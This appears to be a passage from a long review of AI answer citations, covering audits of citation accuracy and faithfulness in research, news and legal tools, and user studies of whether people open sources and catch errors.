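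Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%, while GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. More searching seemed to lower scores. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

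That is plausible, but the scoring may account for part of the fall. The judge compares a sentence with each cited page separately, so it can find that neither page supports a sentence that combines facts from both. Under that rule, the bridge answer's precision would probably drop from 67% to 33%, because neither B nor C supports the whole sentence about length and trams. Agents that read more pages presumably write more such sentences. The software also assumes that a link at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, but the model may not have added the link to support them all.

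Other tests of research agents give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two. On DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks from real users of the search engine Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The choice of test seems to affect the score about as much as the choice of model, so a buyer can learn very little from a single percentage in a vendor's brochure.

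Venkit and colleagues checked every statement against every source that the system listed, including those it hadn't cited for that statement. They found that systems often linked to an irrelevant page when another page on their own list supported the claim. For a reader, this is a failure of *l* that the system could have avoided without searching further. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79% of its citations accurate and 12.5% of its relevant statements lacking support from any listed source. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of relevant statements lacked such support. That figure looks doubtful because 58% of the system's citations were accurate. If both figures were right, nearly all the accurate citations would belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

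#### News

The journalists' category of "significant" sourcing problems is broader than low precision, since it includes answers with no sources. Google's Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The assistants were prompted to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which caused some of the problems. For example, several assistants wrongly claimed that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject.

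Many of the failures were ordinary. ChatGPT gave a Swiss broadcaster detailed figures on Chinese exports and cited two pages, but many of the figures were on neither page. Perplexity put quotation marks around a reworded version of a union leader's remarks about pay cuts and linked to the BBC article that contained the actual remarks. A word-for-word comparison with the article would have caught the error. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some links as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

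The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Between that study and the BBC's part of the new one, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

#### Legal research

Magesh and colleagues tested tools that search a database of real legal documents, so their links seldom lead to invented cases. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis. The researchers point out that a tool could meet such a standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer. They therefore counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it was true but the cited source didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. LexisNexis released a newer version after the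 test.

A reader who only glanced at the source would miss some of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In other answers it presented a party's argument as the court's own view. The words in the judgment might well match such an answer, so a lawyer would have to read enough of it to see whose words they were.

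Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses citations to cases that the database marks as bad law. If so, it removes the citations for the claims that are most likely to be wrong but keeps the claims.

### Correct and faithful citations

All these audits measure only whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the passage to produce it. Readers can't tell whether a citation is faithful from the text, which may be identical either way, so researchers have to change what the model reads and check whether its output changes.

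Wallat and colleagues describe two such tests. In the first, researchers alter the relevant fact in the cited document. If the model relied on that document, it should now write something different or turn to other evidence. In the second, which Khan and Bhuyan adapted, researchers plant words from an answer in another document. Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random. The figure rose to 57% for documents that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and to 55% for those it had cited for something else. The often-quoted 57% comes from documents altered to attract citations, so it isn't the share of unfaithful citations in everyday answers.

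A doctor can still use an unfaithful link to check a dose against a leaflet, but the link misleads her if she assumes the answer came from that leaflet. For instance, if the manufacturer corrects the leaflet, she might expect the system's answer to change too, but a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose. A link that the system found after writing the answer may also make the answer seem better supported than it is, because the system searched for a page that matched what it had already written. The doctor would see one source that supports the answer and could miss others that contradict it.

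Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness is especially important in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and readers may struggle to judge for themselves whether a passage supports a statement. Knowing that the model had used the passage would offer some reassurance, but the model could still have misread it, so readers would have to check the meaning anyway.

### What the answer leaves out

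An answer consisting of one true, well-cited sentence scores 100% on both recall and precision, even if it leaves out everything else that the reader needed. To measure omissions, someone first has to list what the answer should contain:

Coverage = important points in the answer / important points in the source

The denominator of this fraction is hard to determine because it requires a list of everything important in the source. A doctor can listen to a whole recorded consultation and make that list, although people may disagree about what is important. When someone asks a search engine a question, the source is potentially the whole web, so nobody can make a complete list.

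Auditors therefore use rougher measures. Venkit and colleagues asked each system 168 questions on controversial subjects and called an answer one-sided if it lacked points either for or against. Among the deep research modes, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% (GPT-5) to 95% (Copilot). Some of the questions were slanted, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that simply answers that question will give one side. But people do ask questions like that, and an answer can be one-sided even if every link in it is sound. In the news study, journalists found that 14% of answers had significant problems with missing context.

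Links that support an answer can still contribute to an omission. When Belgian journalists asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini answered from two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. None of these pages mentioned the two constitutional changes that allowed him to rule for so long, so a reader could have opened all three links and found nothing wrong.

Sometimes an AI's statement omits a fact that appears elsewhere in the cited document. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The judgment describes that law, but the court struck it down in the same case. Readers can catch this kind of omission if the link opens the full document and they read beyond the matching paragraph.

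Statements that something did not happen pose a related problem. When Georgian journalists asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on their broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. No passage could support this, just as no moment in a recording supports "no masses found". To check such a statement, a reader has to search the source for what is supposedly absent and then decide whether the source would have mentioned it.

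### Sources that are themselves wrong

A reader may open the right passage, find that it supports the statement, and still end up with a false belief. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, therefore recommends asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

Vykopal and colleagues measured support and source reliability together. They rated websites using Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that scores news outlets for accuracy. The share of statements supported by a credible site was 81% for Perplexity, 77% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5 and 72% for Qwen Chat. No more than about 1.4% of any assistant's statements rested on sites with low ratings. Much of the remaining gap comes from unrated sites, which may be reliable.

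Even when the average is low, a fair number of conversations can be affected. About 14% of conversations with GPT-4o and 15% with GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site, compared with roughly 4% for the other two assistants. The OpenAI models also cited far more sources per conversation, which gave them more chances to include a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources, about three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. The researchers had chosen claims that attract misinformation, so ordinary questions would presumably lead to fewer such citations.

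A reference can also be relevant without being authoritative. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) scored 1,517 references from nine assistants in July 2025, giving up to four points each for timeliness, relevance, authority, accuracy and objectivity. Average totals ranged from 11.65 to 15.48 out of 20. Mistral's assistant came second for relevance but last for authority. Its references addressed the question well but often came from people with no particular authority on the subject. One of the two researchers did the initial scoring, so small differences between assistants may not mean much.

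The type of publication matters too. Perplexity based part of an answer about hostility to Tesla on a satirical column without indicating that it was satire. Readers who opened the column might realise this if they knew the programme or the writer. A short extract beside the answer would make the satire harder to recognise, because it would leave out the title and the surrounding jokes.

Reputable journals also publish faulty references. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is only about one in 24,000 of the references the auditors verified, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. Ordinary mistakes are much more common. According to reviews quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*,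 about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, though this may include trivial ones such as a wrong page number. An AI answer may therefore accurately report a journal article that misreports a study it cites, and checking the answer against the article would not reveal the mistake.

A cited passage can also support a statement that is no longer true. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI what standard courts apply in abortion cases. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, that describes the test. *Reynolds* is real, no court had overturned it, and the database displayed a positive symbol beside it. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A lawyer who opened the link would find the test described there, and would have to look up the later history of *Casey* to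 learn that the test was no longer the law.

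## Whether people open the sources they are given

A correct link can only help readers who open it. When opening links is optional, researchers have found that people do so for anywhere from about 1% to 56% of answers. Most of this variation comes from the setting. People using Google at home rarely open sources, while paid participants given hard medical questions do so much more often.

### Field data

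Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that users clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The study covers 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025, and 18% of those searches produced an AI summary. Since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, the click rate for any single link was presumably below 1%.

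The researchers inferred these clicks by running the same searches again in April, collecting up to three links from each summary, and counting a click if the next page the person visited matched one of them. This method misses clicks on a fourth link, or on links that Google had replaced by April. It can also overcount, because a click on an ordinary search result counted towards the summary if the same link appeared in both. The errors would have to be very large to turn 1% into 10%.

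Users also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one). The summary may not explain all of the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, and people may need a website less for those even without a summary.

Readers rarely opened references even before AI summaries existed. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged a month of activity on English Wikipedia for *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) and found about one reference click for every 300 page views. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many readers open references to learn more rather than to check what they have read.

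Chat assistants are harder to study in the field, because public collections of conversations record what people typed but not what they clicked. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 answers from two such collections, together with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small manual check, the software that detected these appeals was right about two thirds of the time. Even after adjusting for that, about 16 answers appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address.

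This gap is probably smaller on users' screens, because the collections don't preserve every link. For example, Perplexity cites its sources, but only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address. The study doesn't show how often people open links, but it suggests that they often read about sources they have no way to open. In 28.7% of cases, the user replied by asking for support or disputing the answer. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the system that made the claim, and may never see a source.

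### Laboratory data

Opening rates are higher in experiments. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to use nine assistants and judge whether their answers were accurate. The instructions did not mention references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the most engagement, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Judging accuracy was the students' whole task, so they had more reason to check references than most users do.

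In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. About two thirds of them saw citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. These participants hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Hovering showed the address but didn't open the source, so this figure is best read as an upper limit on how often people opened one. The rate didn't fall over the ten questions, but the median session lasted 17 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after months of use.

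Some tasks give people a stronger reason to use sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short argumentative essay with an AI research assistant and required them to cite at least four sources. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI answer to each. Half of the AI answers were wrong.

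| Study | Task | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Everyday Google searches | Click on a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Own questions to a chatbot | Mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging answers | Click | About 12% on ChatGPT |
| He and Liu | Essay with four required sources | Click | 5–17% of citations shown |
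| Villavicencio and colleagues | Hard medical questions | Click on a link | 56% of answers |

The 56% figure is for participants who saw an answer with no indication of how uncertain it was. The interface put the links and a search panel in plain view, which the researchers think may have encouraged people to check. The figure shows that people will open sources under favourable conditions, but it would be a poor guide to how often they would do so in an ordinary product.

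Opening rates can also miss checking that people do on pages the chatbot didn't link to. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 people visited while they answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. About two thirds visited at least one page outside AI tools, but the chatbot had linked to only 1% of those pages. A "Web Search" button below the chatbot opened Google results for the question and probably drew people away from the links.

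An independent search can expose an error as well as the cited page can, and sometimes better, since the cited page may be wrong too. So a low rate of opening cited pages on a search engine doesn't prove that nobody is checking. But people can't use an independent search to check claims against a private source, such as the recording of a consultation.

### What people say they do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Reviewing the sources the chatbot provided and looking for more information online were among the most common methods.

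These answers are compatible with a very low opening rate. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations hovered over at least one, but they did so for only 10% of answers. A survey about whether people verify measures something closer to the 42%. Someone who opens one link in a hundred over a month of use can truthfully say "sometimes". Respondents may also count a web search or a talk with a friend as verification. People probably remember the times they checked better than the many times they didn't, and probably want to seem careful.

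Self-reports seem to be more accurate when they concern a specific, recent answer. Villavicencio and colleagues asked participants after each question what they had relied on. Those who saw no uncertainty cue reported using the links for about half of the answers, which is close to the 56% in the logs. They also reported using internet search for about half, but the researchers logged searches for only 34%. Some participants may have searched outside the logged panel, and others may have exaggerated.

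### What changes the rate

#### Layout

He and Liu compared four ways of presenting the same sources. The collapsible version showed small badges in the text, and readers clicked a button to see the full list. The hover version showed a card with the title, website and a short extract when readers moved the mouse over a badge. The footer version listed all the cards below the answer, and the sidebar version placed them beside the sentences that cited them.

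Each person saw about 26 citations. Dividing clicks by citations gives 17% for the collapsible list, 10% for the sidebar, 9% for the footer and 5% for the hover card. Repeat clicks on the same source make these figures slightly too high. The collapsible list initially showed the least and got the most clicks, probably because people using the other three layouts could read an extract without clicking. The click rate therefore understates how much of the sources people saw, but a short extract may leave out the passage that settles the claim.

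People in the hover group opened 1.2 sources on average but had to cite at least four, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them. People in every group spent an average of 15 to 20 seconds on each source they opened, which may be enough to find a date but not to follow an argument.

As the assistant supplied more citations, essays by the sidebar group scored higher than the others on an automated assessment of critical thinking. This is weak evidence that the group checked the assistant's claims, since a well-argued essay can still repeat an error from the assistant.

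#### Uncertainty cues

In the medical experiment, participants checked answers less often when the interface broke each answer into steps and gave every step an uncertainty score. They clicked on links for 32% of answers instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. A single score for the whole answer didn't significantly change either rate, and neither did highlighting uncertain words. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step-by-step scores to judge reliability and felt less need to check elsewhere. The scores came from the same model as the answer, so relying on them replaces an independent check with another AI output.

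Biswas and Lin found that users in ordinary conversations were slightly more likely to ask for support after a hedged answer. The ratio of such requests to simple acceptance was about 10% higher than after other answers.

#### Tone and prior belief

Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!". This had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants who used this version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it, though the true increase could be anywhere from very small to nearly fourfold. If the effect is real, a friendly tone makes people less likely to reject errors even when they check just as often.

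People's existing views of chatbots mattered much more. Those who trusted chatbots less were far more likely to visit outside pages. Checking was also largely a fixed habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an outside page for all six questions and 63 for none. The researchers measured trust at the end of the session, so checking may have influenced it, but that wouldn't explain why so many people checked every time or not at all.

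#### Stakes

There is less evidence on whether people check more when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check. Biswas and Lin identified the conversations with the most requests for support and objections. This group included about 14% of technical help conversations and 5% of writing conversations. Higher stakes may explain the difference, but technical advice also fails in ways that users notice at once. None of these studies varied the stakes while logging which sources people opened.

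### Citations as a sign of trustworthiness

A citation can affect readers who never open it. Ding and colleagues expected this because a citation suggests that someone else endorses the answer, and because being able to check the answer may reassure readers even if they don't do it. They also drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. If that is right, a citation that increases trust could make readers less likely to check the answer.

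One paper reports that citations raised trust even when they were random. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers gave some participants links that the software had picked at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, so the extra four added almost nothing.

The evidence that random citations raise trust is weak. In the paper's regression, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation. A random one scored 0.27 lower than a relevant one, a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. The standard errors are about 0.09, so this gain could easily be due to chance. The regression also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that relevant-looking citations raise trust a little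 and that irrelevant ones may too.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Either they checked because they were doubtful, or what they saw made them doubtful. The first explanation fits somewhat better, because their trust in later answers didn't fall after a check, even when the cited address had nothing to do with the question.

In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues found that showing sources did not clearly increase trust. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw source icons below the answer, others saw various signs of the chatbot's confidence, and a control group saw only the answer. People trusted the version with source icons slightly more than one with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than the answer alone. Once they learned whether the answer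 was right, the differences between versions disappeared.

The two results may not conflict. In the smaller study, the effect of a relevant citation was about a sixth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would probably not have counted as significant in the larger study, because only about 520 people saw the source icons, a similar number saw the plain answer, and the analysis corrected for comparing six versions. The icons were also part of a screenshot and couldn't be clicked, which makes them a weaker signal than a working link. Both experiments suggest that the effect on a single answer is small, and neither followed people for long enough to see whether it grows or fades.

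### Selective checking

So far, a low opening rate may look like carelessness. The alternative is that readers ration their attention sensibly, because most answers are right and checking takes time. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability *p*, and that an undetected error would cost the reader an amount *L*. With *l* and *d* as in the chain, opening the link is worth its cost *k* only if

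p × l × d × L > k.

If 5% of answers are wrong, *l* is 0.8, *d* is 0.7 and a check takes one minute, opening the link is worthwhile for the reader only if an error would waste more than about 36 minutes of her time. An error about an actor's age would rarely waste that much. But *L* includes only the reader's own loss. If the error would harm a patient or a defendant instead, a reader who checks only when it benefits her will check too little.

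Some of the evidence fits this account. Survey respondents said they check more when the subject is important. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues were more likely to visit outside pages when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Even never checking may have been reasonable, since a right answer earned participants only 10p, about half a minute's pay at the study's hourly rate.

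But selective checking catches errors only if readers doubt the wrong answers, and the evidence that they do is less encouraging. Yazan and colleagues found no relationship between whether the chatbot was wrong and whether people checked. Warren and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5 before telling them whether the answers were right. Wrong answers, which included advice to water a snake plant every day, averaged 3.63, and right ones 3.78. Yazan and colleagues used questions on which chatbots make plausible mistakes, so people may do better with more obvious errors.

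In the medical experiment, participants checked right and wrong answers at similar rates when they had no uncertainty cues. With the step-by-step scores, they searched the web for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. Without cues, they searched for 34% of all answers, so the scores may have removed mostly unnecessary searches. We can't tell whether link clicks followed the same pattern, because the paper's figures for clicks on right and wrong answers don't match its overall figure. Participants' final answers were no more accurate with the scores.

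There is also a limit to what good selection can achieve. If readers open sources for a share *R* of answers and a share *p* of answers are wrong, then

o ≤ R / p,

because even a perfect reader can't open more wrong answers than she opens in total. At an opening rate of 1% and an error rate of 5%, she would reach at most 20% of the errors. If she chose at random, she would reach 1%. Readers could therefore be sensible individually while nearly all the errors went unopened.

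To find out which account is right, researchers would need to log which sources people open in a real product, then have experts audit a random sample of the answers, including those whose sources nobody opened. If readers select well, they should open sources much more often for wrong answers than for right ones, and the errors they miss should mostly be harmless. If they open sources at the same rate for both, their selection isn't helping. A second test would compare tools with different error rates. Sensible readers should check more once they have had time to learn that a tool is unreliable, while people acting from habit shouldn't. In both tests, researchers would have to record searches elsewhere as well as clicks on links, or they would count someone who looks up every answer on Google as someone who never checks.

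## Whether seeing the source helps people catch errors

A reader who opens the source still has to notice if the statement doesn't match it, which is the factor *d* in the chain. In experiments, people miss many errors even with the evidence in front of them, and how many they miss depends heavily on what the interface shows them.

### Full article, excerpt or explanation

The clearest comparison comes from an experiment by Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. People checked AI answers using a full article, three retrieved paragraphs or an AI-written explanation. The 162 American participants saw five entries for each of three articles, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. They marked each entry correct or incorrect, and could click a button to see their group's supporting material.

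The AI system's real answers were all correct, so the researchers asked the same model for "plausible but incorrect" ones and mixed them in. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the true location was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
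| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (computed) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (computed) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The three groups' overall accuracy doesn't differ significantly, and the AI explanation nearly halves the time. But 70% of the answers were right, so someone who accepted every answer without reading would score 70%. To tell whether people caught errors, we need their scores on the wrong answers alone.

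We can work this out from the averages. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they rejected, which is the detection rate. Then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3b

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2b − 1).

For the explanation group, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5% = −5.7%, so *b*, the share of errors people caught, is about 41%. The same calculation gives 74% for the full article and 81% for the three paragraphs. The gap is smaller in overall accuracy because the explanation group also rejected very few right answers. Compared with the full-article group, it gained about five points of overall accuracy on the right answers and lost about ten on the wrong ones.

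These rates assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, but small differences from 30% would barely change them. The significance tests reported with the paper's chart of accuracy on wrong answers are consistent with these rates. The explanation group scored 1.2 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.8 below the paragraph group.

The analysis included a person's answers on an article only if they had opened the full article at least once or, in the other groups, had opened the support for at least four of the five answers. The figures therefore measure detection among people who opened the supporting material, so they aren't directly comparable to the share of errors that users of an ordinary product would catch. People who had opened the full article still missed about a quarter of the errors, though some may not have consulted it for every answer.

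#### Why the paragraphs did well

The search program looked for paragraphs that shared words with the answer. If the answer was "Alberta, Canada" and the article was about Scotland, a participant could reject the answer because nothing in the paragraphs supported it. Participants could also reject a right answer for this reason if the search missed the relevant paragraph. This may be why the paragraph group caught the most errors but also rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for the group that saw the full article. Irons and colleagues likewise suspect that people preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't show whether it was right.

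In signal detection theory, the three groups differ mainly in their criterion, meaning how reluctant they were to call an answer wrong. Their sensitivity, meaning how well they told wrong answers from right ones, differs little. A standard measure of it is z(b) − z(1 − a), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. This is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation. The criterion is 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively, so the explanation seems to have made people much more reluctant to reject an answer. These figures are rough because they use group averages and because people shown the explanation may have relied on it instead of judging the answers themselves.

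#### What the explanation group saw

The researchers instructed the model that had written the answers to justify them, but told participants in the explanation group that "a different AI" would check each answer and say whether it was correct. The model's explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers anyway. If participants followed the explanations' conclusions, the 41% would mostly measure how often the model failed to follow its instructions. An AI checker instructed to find errors might have led people to catch more of them. The result is therefore best read as a warning about explanations that defend an answer, which chatbots also usually give when asked why they said something.

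People didn't seem to notice the problem. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group trusted the AI that supplied the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the paragraph group. But that group didn't trust its supporting material any more than the other groups trusted theirs.

#### Answers that draw on a whole document

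Participants found it harder to judge lists and summaries than single facts. All three groups were similarly accurate on the location of a study and the technology it used. The full-article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group on threats, main findings and recommended actions. It was also more accurate than the paragraph group on these, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08 after correction).

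This was an exploratory analysis of three articles, so it's weaker evidence than the main result. But we should expect excerpts to do worse here, because if an answer lists four threats to an animal and the search finds paragraphs about only three, a reader can't tell whether the fourth is invented. She also can't tell whether the list left out a fifth. A sensible interface would show the excerpt first and let her open the full document, which participants in the paragraph group couldn't open.

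### Explanations and links together

In the CSIRO experiment, the explanation replaced the source. Most chat assistants instead write an explanation and put links beside it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these two features separately and together. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The explanation gave the supporting details that a chatbot normally writes after its answer.

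| What came with the answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. With both, people were only slightly more accurate on the AI's wrong answers than with neither, so the explanations seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

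The absolute numbers are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. People would presumably have answered everyday questions correctly more often on their own, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the absolute numbers.

Participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that had links. On wrong answers, those who opened a link were correct 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who were offered links but didn't open any, and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so the more careful participants may account for some of the difference. Links didn't seem to make people who ignored them more gullible, even though citations can raise trust. Those people did slightly better on average than people who had no links.

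Of the people who opened a link, 63% still gave the wrong answer, perhaps partly because the pages didn't settle the question. To get links for a wrong answer, the researchers asked the search engine Perplexity why that answer was correct and picked three of its sources at random. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but a page about Brazil, for example, might not give the population of the whole continent. The 37.0% therefore reflects failures of *l* as well as *d*.

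A smaller study before the experiment shows how a link can help when the source contains the right fact. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources.

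#### Errors that readers can see without a source

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants were correct 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 16.7% when it didn't.

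An explanation can help a reader catch an error if it contains enough detail to check. But nearly 70% of participants accepted the answer even when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. The researchers also didn't assign contradictions to questions at random, and with only three questions, they can't rule out that these were easier. As models improve, they will probably contradict themselves less often, and readers will have this clue less often.

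#### A result that points the other way

Explanations don't always increase overreliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

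People used the wrong verdicts 39% of the time when given an explanation of the verdict, 32% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% when given neither. These differences weren't significant. But both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55–57% with one.

The difference from the CSIRO result may come from access to the evidence. In the CSIRO experiment, people given an explanation couldn't see the article at all, whereas here they could open the evidence with one click, and nearly all of them opened at least some. They could also choose "do more research" without deciding that the system was wrong, which made wrong verdicts easier to avoid, but they chose it for about a quarter of the correct verdicts too. Every group saw the system's verdict, so the experiment didn't test whether showing a verdict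 is itself harmful.

The researchers removed source names from the evidence documents, and many participants complained. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format or from whether it contained statistics. Designers who show excerpts should probably keep the publisher and title visible, since otherwise readers will look for worse clues.

### Evidence and verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind varied the parts of an AI system's help one at a time to find out which part causes trouble. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. They showed different parts of this output to separate groups of paid raters, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which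 the fact-checker was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time.

Raters without help were correct on 69.3% of these sentences. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations were correct on 73.3%, and this was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%).

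When raters also saw the reasoning and the verdict, they did even better on the sentences the fact-checker judged correctly, at 84–86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Wrong verdicts shown with a confidence score also reduced raters' accuracy. The result for a verdict alone was inconclusive, so people may defer mainly to verdicts that come with reasons or a confidence score.

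Showing raters search results without selected quotations had little effect, which suggests that finding the relevant passage was what helped. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts also had little effect. Debate had worked much better for the judges of science-fiction questions described earlier, but those judges couldn't read the stories, while these raters could search the web.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They compared passages from a search engine with explanations from a language model in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers, who relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

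The likely explanation is that a source leaves the reader to judge the statement herself, while a verdict does not. To check a statement, she has to find the relevant passage, compare it with the statement and decide whether they agree. A system that finds the passage saves her time but leaves the comparison to her, so she may notice that an irrelevant passage doesn't contain what the statement says. If a system gives a verdict, she can accept it without comparing anything, and may not notice a mistake unless she makes the comparison herself. Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that automating the gathering of information tends to help people, while automating the decision makes it harder for them to notice errors.

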